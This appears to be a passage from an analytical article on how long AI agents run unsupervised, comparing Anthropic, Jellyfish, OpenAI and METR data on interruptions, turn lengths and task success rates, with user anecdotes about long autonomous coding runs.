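By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

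Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who check every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Harder tasks could also produce more interruptions. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning.

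Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
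| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with the model's ability to keep going. Even a better model would need the user to supply a password or settle an undecided design choice. Clearer instructions at the start might lengthen many turns as much as a new model would. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so frequent questions don't prove good judgement.

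Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. It can't reliably connect their separate requests into sessions, so it examined nearly a million individual tool calls instead. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These are upper limits, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where users can check the agent's code by running it. Anthropic thinks trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work takes more effort.

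### What agents do during the longest turns

In Anthropic's June study of Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16.

Jellyfish Research found that turns lasted one minute at the median, eight minutes at the 95th percentile and 94 minutes at the 99.9th. Jellyfish counts any turn shorter than a minute as one minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The 94-minute figure is not evidence that the longest turns had doubled since January, because Jellyfish studied a different group of users and could not separate interactive sessions from unattended ones.

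The longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.404 commits, about 20 times as many as turns in the shortest 90%. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that long runs are more productive, but the long turns produced fewer commits per minute, since each lasted at least 94 minutes and most of the short ones lasted about a minute.

Waiting accounts for some of that. In a small sample of the longest turns, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. Jellyfish concludes that agents are probably not active throughout a long turn. Work on login and access systems had the least idle time, while work on user interfaces and data pipelines involved long waits for tests and other jobs.

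Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of the turns below the 90th percentile. It measures supervision as the share of a turn during which the person is active. Two minutes of typing is 40% of a five-minute turn but 2% of a 100-minute one, so the longest turns would show low supervision even if people were active for just as many minutes.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

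OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about agents in its own research. It measures their running time in "agent-workdays" of eight hours. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September post, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures running time and doesn't mean that each researcher has the output of three more.

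By October, the number had risen again to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For someone who works five days a week, that would be about eight agent-workdays per working day, more than double the August figure if OpenAI counted the same way both times.

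These totals are a poor measure of how long any one run lasted. A single agent can't run for more than 24 hours in a day, and 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 hours, so researchers must have run agents in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Sixteen agents could together reach the daily average by running for less than three hours each.

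The success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, 35% of jobs launching one, and only 25% of jobs writing code for inference (running finished models). iXBT also reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

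OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, Infobae reports. The effect could be large. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on inference jobs, but monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success would rise from 30% to 47%. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder jobs of the same length.

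In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is about work under human direction, so it is consistent with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of less than a day.

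OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes reported in September and left out the uncertain ones, which could raise or lower the rates. Errors that look like successes are a particular worry. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

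### Naam's argument against task-length tests

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that data from inside AI companies should replace task-length tests as a guide to what agents can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from data for a single period, which Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

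METR's results suggest much longer times. METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam estimates 80% horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. The horizon has doubled with each increase of about five points in the index. The resulting estimates, roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, produce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps mentioned earlier.

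Naam attributes the gap to two limits of METR's test, its clean tasks and its use of people new to a project. A specialist might finish up to ten times as fast, but the estimates would still be three or four times too long. The more important claim is that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% figure has grown slowly.

The best reply concerns the choice of 80%. OpenAI's published rates for two ranges of task length are enough for a rough estimate with METR's own curve, treating the tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges:

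| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 80% horizon hardly moved in seven months, much as Naam describes. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. METR's own doubling times range from about three to six and a half months, depending on the starting date. The same data can therefore show near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate used.

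The 80% figures are also the less reliable of the two, because they lie far outside the range of the data. They depend heavily on what the agents were asked to do. If even the easiest kind of work has a success rate of 79%, an average over all kinds will reach 80% only on very short tasks, even if agents handle some longer ones well. Mistakes in the estimates of human time can also make the 80% horizon too short. If some tasks labelled as three hours really take 20 minutes and others take ten hours, success will seem to depend less on length than it does.

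The tasks in OpenAI's data also change from month to month, which weakens the data as a record of progress. METR gives different models the same tasks, so an improvement in its results is easier to attribute to the agent. However, the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update for METR describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Naam is right that, in practice, a horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent will reliably do several hours of someone's own work. The OpenAI and Google figures are the best evidence so far of how far short an agent can fall. The evidence that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold, a few months of data and a changing set of tasks. A stronger test would be for a company to set aside a fixed sample of real research tasks and give it to each new model.

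### Anecdotes from users

Some users report runs far longer than any in the turn-length data. These reports are anecdotes, and people whose runs failed have less reason to talk about them.

Wesley ter Haar, chief AI officer of Monks, a marketing agency owned by S4 Capital, says its coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch without making mistakes. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that staff first write detailed requirements. Several agents then divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review one another's work. Ter Haar said developers had to write instructions for this teamwork until a few months earlier, but current models organise it themselves.

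Ter Haar gave no count of runs or of errors found afterwards, so "not making mistakes" may mean only that the agents' own checks passed. The hours are also for a team and include an unknown amount of waiting. The agency finds agents less useful where it has no requirements to test against. When its marketers ask for bolder ideas, they may get 50 that look interesting, of which only five are acceptable.

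In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the developer Dan Holloran (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a small computer starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. A lead agent lists the jobs, beginning with broken code, and gives each one to a separate worker. The worker must run the project's checks and then send its changes to another copy of Claude, which reviews them without seeing the worker's reasoning. The worker and reviewer repeat this until the reviewer finds no more problems.

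Holloran approves every change before it becomes part of a project. One session in November proposed 36 sets of changes, and Holloran accepted 33 of them within a few hours. The agents had also written 98 notes about past problems for later sessions, including some that corrected earlier notes. But the work was still split into many separate runs, around 750 in five months, like that of the scheduled mail-sorting agent described earlier. Anthropic's study of turn lengths would have left them all out, because a script starts each one.
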